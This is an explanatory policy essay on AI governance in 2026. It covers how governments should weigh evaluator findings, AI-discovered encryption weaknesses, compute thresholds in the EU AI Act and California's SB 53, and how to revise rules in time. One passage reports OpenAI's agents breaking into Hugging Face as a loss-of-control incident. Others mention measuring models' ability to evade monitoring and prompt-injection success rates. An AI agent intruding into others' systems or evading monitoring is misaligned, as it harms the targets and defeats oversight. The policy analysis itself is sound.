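A government that can't inspect the evidence has to judge the assessor instead, and in particular how much more likely the assessor is to announce a finding when it is true than when it is false.

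Suppose a minister initially thinks there is a 30% chance that progress at Anthropic has doubled. If it has, METR would report a doubling 80% of the time. If it hasn't, METR would mistakenly report one 10% of the time. The probability that a reported doubling is real is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%.

If METR would make that mistake 40% of the time, the probability is only 46%. Publishing the evidence would help outsiders decide which error rate is closer to the truth. Without it, they have to rely on METR's record and incentives.

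Several facts favour METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, it had criticised the company's earlier reports, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration. But people at an organisation that studies dangerous AI may be quicker than others to see danger. Anthropic's agreement adds less than it seems to because, although the company knows the data better than anyone, it was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. The same applies to its announcement five days later that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

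How much this matters depends on what the government wants to do. Under the cost-loss rule, a duty to report on research automation is worthwhile whether the probability is 46% or 77%, because it imposes little burden. A limit on the pace of development might require a probability of at least 60%, in which case the decision depends on evidence the minister has not seen. The government should insist that someone it trusts read that evidence before it imposes such a limit.

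### Two sets of findings about encryption

In late 2026, AI companies announced two discoveries about cryptography within a week of each other. Outsiders could check one almost immediately but could barely check the other.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which hides information in problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra mathematical structure, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the proofs came in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

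A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for key exchange and digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The assessment is dated November, so the panel's members had probably seen the work before the public did. On 3 December NIST, which issued both standards, announced that it had assessed the results and still had confidence in the standards.

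Checking was quick because a mathematical proof contains all the evidence needed to verify it. Anyone can run the checker without trusting Anthropic or having access to its model. The checker can't show whether a theorem threatens the encryption that banks use, but the encryption standards are also public, so cryptographers could compare the theorem with them.

Meanwhile, on 2 December, three American federal bodies, including the NSA, warned the public about different discoveries. They said American companies had disclosed findings that affected some cryptography in current use, but they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could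 not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a weakness that is harmless to shoppers today could still expose information that a state must keep secret for decades. But readers had to work that out for themselves, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

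The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed these discoveries were unrelated to the four papers. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) recounts a later New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

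On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They saw no immediate threat to the public and wrote that the new standards were unaffected. They did not mention a pause, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

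The companies did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. So outsiders can't check whether the weaknesses exist, how serious they are or how promptly the companies reported them. Bitcoin owners can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that protects their coins. The two companies made discoveries separately, but they did not say that they had found the same weaknesses, so one company's discovery doesn't necessarily confirm the other's.

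Disclosing this evidence could be more dangerous than disclosing most commercial secrets, because a proof that a cipher is weak may show attackers how to break it. The companies' behaviour provides some indirect evidence. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now, which would be expensive to do just for publicity.

A company could offer stronger evidence that an encryption system is weak without publishing its method. An outsider could encrypt a random number with a small version of the system, and the company could prove its ability by recovering the number. But this would reveal which system is weak, and the government may not want that known. It would be safer to let a few independent cryptographers read the findings in confidence and publish only their verdict. Their verdict would deserve more trust than a similar one about the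 pace of research, because competent mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct.

The NSA has presumably been able to check the findings, but it is not neutral, because it also breaks foreign codes. A pause could have been a sensible precaution or a way for the agency to keep useful knowledge to itself, and outsiders can't tell which. Governments that want to advise their own citizens can at least rely on a weaker premise. Quantum computers had already given them good reason to recommend the new standards, and the December warnings strengthen the case for hurrying.

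### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator learns a good deal from talking to staff, so it matters what staff think they are allowed to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

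The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

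Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what METR learns, because METR also works with its competitors and a careless remark could reveal a trade secret. But even if OpenAI is right, employees elsewhere may conclude that it is safest to tell evaluators little. METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic, and it would have learned less if each of them had worried about being fired.

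### Remedies

A legal right of access would stop a company from choosing its assessors or turning them away. The European Commission already has one, and it covers documents as well as models, so the Commission might be able to demand the kind of data that METR saw if it could connect that data to a systemic risk. AISI has no such right. British parliamentary committees can order people to produce papers, but they can do little to enforce the order, especially against a company based in California. The US Congress is better placed, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. But a subpoena produces documents only once, and an evaluator needs access again for each new model.

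Access to documents is of limited use if employees are afraid to explain them. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report wrongdoing, but Korbak's account involves a researcher talking to an evaluator as part of his work. Legislators could protect employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions in good faith, while keeping the evaluator liable for any secret it leaks. Companies would also benefit, because everyone would know in advance which conversations are allowed.

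Evaluators can be made independent of a developer's money more easily than of the access it gives them. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well by the first standard. The second is harder to meet because, as METR acknowledges, AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and Anthropic did so for the November assessment. A government could charge developers a fee and have a public body choose and pay the evaluators. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, as they might under Anthropic's draft bill, which would let companies pay their evaluators directly.

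Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluator's. This would also make bad or overly friendly evaluators easier to spot. She concedes that trade secrets make full openness impossible. About six weeks later, METR had to publish its most important assessment without most of the best evidence, which shows how little an evaluator can do about this alone. One compromise would be to give each redaction an expiry date. Training methods that are valuable today may be common knowledge in 18 months, and METR could then publish what it saw. The release would come too late for the first decision, but it would let outsiders check whether METR had deserved their trust.

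Governments can also use several assessors. If two assessors are each wrong 20% of the time and make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same data from the same company, they could both be wrong close to 20% of the time. METR partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so an official who hears the same conclusion from all three should ask whether they reached it separately.

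Assessors with different access can be useful even when they disagree. As of August, Epoch AI, working from public models, had found no recent acceleration on its index. METR, using internal data, found a clear acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models account for much of the difference. If he is right, a government that wants early warning should ask companies for those scores, confidentially if necessary, because by the time a model is public, its developer may already be using a better one.

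## Whether premises can be revised in time

An assessor's conclusion can go out of date even if the assessor saw all the evidence and was right at the time. Laws are especially vulnerable because legislators may not revisit a number or definition for years after writing it into law.

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for rules that avoid this problem in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010). They used the term "planned adaptation" to mean that a government commits in advance both to revising a rule as knowledge improves and to producing that knowledge. They found few examples in American health, safety and environmental law. One was the limit on fine particles in the air. Scientists still disagreed about which particles did the damage when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limit in 1997, so Congress paid for a large research programme to inform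 the next decision.

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study regulation at Duke University, distinguish discretionary adaptation, in which officials have to make a new decision, from automatic adaptation, in which a formula changes the rule. The difference matters most when officials are too busy or divided to act.

### Seven ways to revise a premise

| Method | Example | What happens if officials do nothing |
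|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | American air quality limits, every five years | The old limit stays |
| Interim update | Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report | People keep using the old edition |
| Expiry clause | Surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act | The power ends |
| Trigger tied to a measurement | Extra weeks of American unemployment benefit | The rule changes anyway |
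| Power delegated to an agency | The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold | The old number stays |
| Experts' right to raise an alert | The AI Act's scientific panel | The model keeps its old legal status |
| Public record of corrections | Ministers' corrections in the British Parliament | The error stands |

Setting a review date does not guarantee that the review will be finished on time. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main limits every five years. The agency set a limit on particles in 1987 but did not finish the next review until 1997, after the American Lung Association had sued it.

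Interim updates are faster because they cover only the findings that have changed. Living guidelines for Covid-19 drugs worked this way. But an update doesn't oblige anyone to act, and people may go on quoting the main report.

An expiry clause puts the burden on people who want to keep a rule. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act, but in 2006 made 14 permanent. A useful rule can also lapse because legislators can't agree.

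Automatic triggers are the fastest method, but they respond only to what they were written to measure. American states pay unemployment benefit for longer when the unemployment rate among insured workers reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer higher than in the recent past. In December 2010 Congress let states look back three years so that the extra benefits would not end in places that still needed them. If-then commitments for AI can fail in the same way.

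Delegation lets an agency change a number within months, without a new law. Lobbyists then target the agency, which may choose not to use its power. An expert alert brings in people who have no stake in defending the existing rule, but they can only ask for action.

A public record of corrections helps later readers more than the people who have already acted on a mistake. British ministers can use Hansard, the official record of debates, to correct what they told Parliament. This procedure doesn't cover the open letter of April 2026 that said AI capabilities were doubling every four months, because the ministers sent it to business leaders, not to Parliament.

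### Why governments counted operations

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computing the training will take. For a language model, the usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. Each token of training text requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

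In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that language models' prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute rises. Larger models were also better at writing software and answering questions, so compute became a reasonable guide to ability. A compute threshold also suited legislators because it lets a company work out in advance whether a law will cover its model, and it exempts anyone who cannot afford an enormous training run.

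A compute threshold depends on the premises that more compute makes a model more capable and that the amount needed for a given ability stays roughly the same. The second premise has become much less accurate over time.

### Three laws and their numbers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. No model was then known to have exceeded that threshold. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so its drafters knew that the significance of a given amount of compute depends on the kind of model. They told the Commerce Department to keep the definitions up to date. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the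 order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended both the 10²⁶ threshold, which had never been changed, and the procedure for updating it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

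The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the stricter category, based on its benchmark results, its autonomy or its number of business users, among other criteria. The Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a "qualified alert". On paper this is the best of the three designs, because it combines a simple number with ways to change it and make exceptions to it. But the Commission has to decide to use them, and the scientists may have too little information to raise an alert about a model whose developer has published little.

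California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the National Law Review explains. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can change them.

Earlier proposals would have allowed faster changes. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the replacement of that power with the yearly report among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

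SB 53 does include the other half of planned adaptation, which is generating evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's disclosure and reporting duties as a way to do this. California may therefore learn quickly that a definition is wrong but still have to wait for its legislature to correct it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

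### Kaplan's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

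In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line. If they are, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, and a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations isn't one, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the public may not have lost much yet, but a less open company could use the same gap to publish nothing.

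Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that the same result takes a sixth as much compute a year later. After t years, matching a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations requires

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations.

| Years since the law set its number | To match a model that took 10²⁶ | To match a model that took 10²⁵ |
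|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After two years, a developer could build a model as capable as the ones the legislators had in mind with less than 3% of the compute specified in the law. The rate at which efficiency improves is uncertain and probably varies by ability. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute needed after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 11% of the amount in the law.

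A fixed computing threshold can also become too strict. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more companies will exceed it as computing gets cheaper. The threshold can therefore cover a growing number of large but unremarkable models while missing small, very capable ones.

These two problems require opposite corrections. California would have to raise its threshold as training runs grow to keep covering only the leading models, but lower it each year to keep covering any model with a given dangerous ability. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition fitted to models at the frontier. But in the law's findings, quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators accepted that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and require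 another law. If the department raises the threshold to follow its instructions, more models with dangerous abilities could fall outside the statute.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute works best as a first filter. It can identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests can then determine which safeguards a model needs. On this view, a filter that misses some capable models is still useful as long as it catches the first model with each new ability. The first developer to reach an ability usually uses more compute than those who copy it later.

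Kaplan's disclosure weakens this argument for a threshold of 10²⁶, since some of the models that advanced the frontier were below it. It weakens the argument less for the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments as well as to train the final model.

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. The evidence since then favours her view, but it doesn't show that governments should stop asking about compute, because a threshold that triggers only a short report does little harm when it is wrong.

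Another argument for compute is that outsiders can check it. According to the California Department of Technology, the state's yearly review must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. But Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. An outsider who relied on them might have wrongly concluded that the law covered a model. Inspectors could do better with access to a company's records, but needing that access removes much of compute's advantage over testing.

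The problem is more serious for international agreements. A country can watch for the data centres that large training runs need. One concern is that if leading models need less compute, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to build dangerous models.

### What could replace them

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms, at least those that improve the first stage of training.

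It doesn't account for what reinforcement learning adds later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports figures from Kaplan's article that show how much reinforcement learning can add.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
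| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have treated the three Claude models as equals and GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may create safety problems of its own. Companies calculate loss on different collections of text, so a regulator could not apply one limit to all of them.

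Anthropic would measure what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how the company divides its computing power among different uses. Outside evaluators with access to internal data would check the figures. These measurements come much closer to what governments want to know, but a developer can't use them before training to find out whether a law will apply. Measuring abilities is also becoming more difficult, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR paper from November.

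Legislators could instead base rules on a company's size. A Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Accountants can check spending, and a more efficient algorithm would exempt a company only if the savings took it below $5 million. But the rule would cover a rich company with a harmless model and miss a small company with a dangerous one.

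A California ballot measure proposed for 2026 combined the approaches. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a new commission would have regulated companies above a certain size whose systems exceeded a capability threshold set by the commission itself.

A workable rule could keep the compute threshold for deciding which developers must notify the government, and use test results to decide which models need expensive safeguards. A formula written into the law would lower the threshold each January, much as tax authorities already adjust tax brackets for inflation. Developers would know the threshold years ahead, and it would keep moving even if officials did nothing. The formula would need a lower limit, or the rule would eventually cover university projects.

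### A gap that no threshold would have closed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California did not think the incident met SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt, so the problem was the injury requirement rather than the compute threshold. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and it was the first major AI company to ask for changes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

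The law had relied on an unwritten premise that serious incidents would involve visible harm, mostly from models already in use. A review limited to definitions such as "frontier model" might never have examined that premise.

Without waiting for the review, Newsom convened a group of experts in September and published their recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. State officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

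California went from the incident to detailed proposals in under four months, faster than its yearly review would have allowed. But the proposals still need legislation, and they came only after a public failure. A capable model just below the compute threshold might never cause an incident that prompts such a revision.

### The Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report is an example of a gentler kind of revision. Its first edition appeared in January 2025. By October its writers thought AI was moving too quickly for a yearly report, so they published a short update on abilities and risks, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains the decision and summarises the changes. The table combines figures from both texts.

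| Measure | Around the first edition | By the first update |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 fields | About 5% | About 26% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | About 10% | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | About 75% | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | About 40% | Over 60% |
| Time horizon for software tasks, 50% success | About 40 minutes | Over 2 hours |

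The update also gives a time horizon of 18 minutes for a year earlier. Growth from 18 minutes to two hours in 12 months implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months, as does growth from 40 minutes to two hours between January and August.

Bengio and colleagues found that these gains came mainly from new training techniques and more computing power during use, not from larger models. They published this finding in an update within weeks of Newsom signing SB 53, more than a year before Kaplan's disclosure. An official who read the update could have seen that the premise behind compute thresholds was weakening. But nobody had to respond, because the update recommends no policy and no law refers to it.

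The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, covered safeguards. It found that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Developers' figures showed that attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time if they had ten tries.

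These findings age at different rates. A benchmark score may be out of date within weeks, while the finding that determined attackers can get past safeguards is more likely to last. An update that marked each finding as likely to last for months or for years would help officials decide what to recheck. Both updates are also separate documents, so someone who reads only the first edition can't tell which findings have changed.

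The second full edition, from February 2026, used evidence up to December 2025. If the next one appears in February 2027, some readers will be relying on evidence that is 14 months old. Using AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks, 4.7 months, the time horizon will have grown by a factor of

2^(14/4.7) ≈ 7.9.

A single update halfway through, with evidence up to July 2026, would reduce the longest gap to seven months and the growth to about 2.8-fold. Three evenly spaced updates would reduce the growth to about 1.7-fold. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first update or two, which helps because each update takes time from the same small group of experts.

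The doubling time is also a premise that needs revising. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to models that reason at length before answering. An official who uses last year's doubling time to schedule updates may schedule too few.

### How often to revise

Revision isn't free. Suppose that each review costs R, including officials' time, lobbying and companies' legal fees. Suppose also that the yearly damage from an ageing rule starts at zero after each review and then grows by k every year. With a review every T years, the average cost per year is

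R/T + kT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2R/k). If a review costs $4 million and k is $8 million, the best interval is one year. If the technology speeds up so that k is four times as high, the best interval falls to six months, not three. The government would get the same result by cutting the cost of a review to $1 million, for example by letting a formula make routine changes.

Lobbying is the hardest of these drawbacks to estimate. Opponents of SB 53 succeeded in removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions and the independent audits planned from 2030, and in raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Fourteen months later, the governor's experts were recommending compulsory independent testing. Small companies had a fair reason to want a higher threshold, and nobody can say whether audits due in 2030 would have prevented anything in 2026. But each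 review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they can usually afford more lobbyists than their critics can.

The same people also tend to move between governments, research institutes and companies. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are a good reason to publish who asked for each change and why, although they don't make these people's advice wrong.

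### The EU's postponement

The EU changed its AI Act in 2026 without finding anything new about what AI can do. The Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including software that helps public authorities decide who gets benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

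In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties were due, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

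The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Developers can show they comply with the Act by following European standards, but the bodies that write them had missed their deadlines. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Finally, the Commission wanted to reduce costs for European companies.

The first two reasons were true, and anyone could check them. Without standards, a small developer would have had to guess what "appropriate" human oversight meant and risk a fine for guessing wrong. The third reason could have been given just as easily when the EU passed the Act in 2024, so it can't explain why the dates needed to change in 2026.

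Critics, including more than 100 civil society groups, saw the package as deregulation. Supporters tend not to mention that, because of the delay, someone wrongly refused housing benefit by a faulty system in early 2027 will not have the protection the Act had promised, though data protection and discrimination law will still apply. The delay also increases the number of exempt systems, because the Act largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly or public authorities use them.

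Companies that had bet on a delay saved the money that others spent preparing on time, so more companies will bet on a delay next time. This may be the postponement's most lasting harm, because companies prepare for a deadline only if they believe it will hold.

The Commission first proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the later dates as a final limit. The EU chose fixed dates instead. That was probably the better choice, since companies help write the standards and could have delayed their own obligations by working slowly.

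From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans AI apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent. The EU added this ban in response to a harm that had grown since 2024, which shows that it can use a revision to add protection as well as postpone it.

Officials who postpone a rule can make it easier to tell whether they are adapting or just delaying by naming the premise that failed, publishing the evidence, and stating what would justify bringing the rule forward again. In this case, the EU could have applied the duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping records, from the original date.
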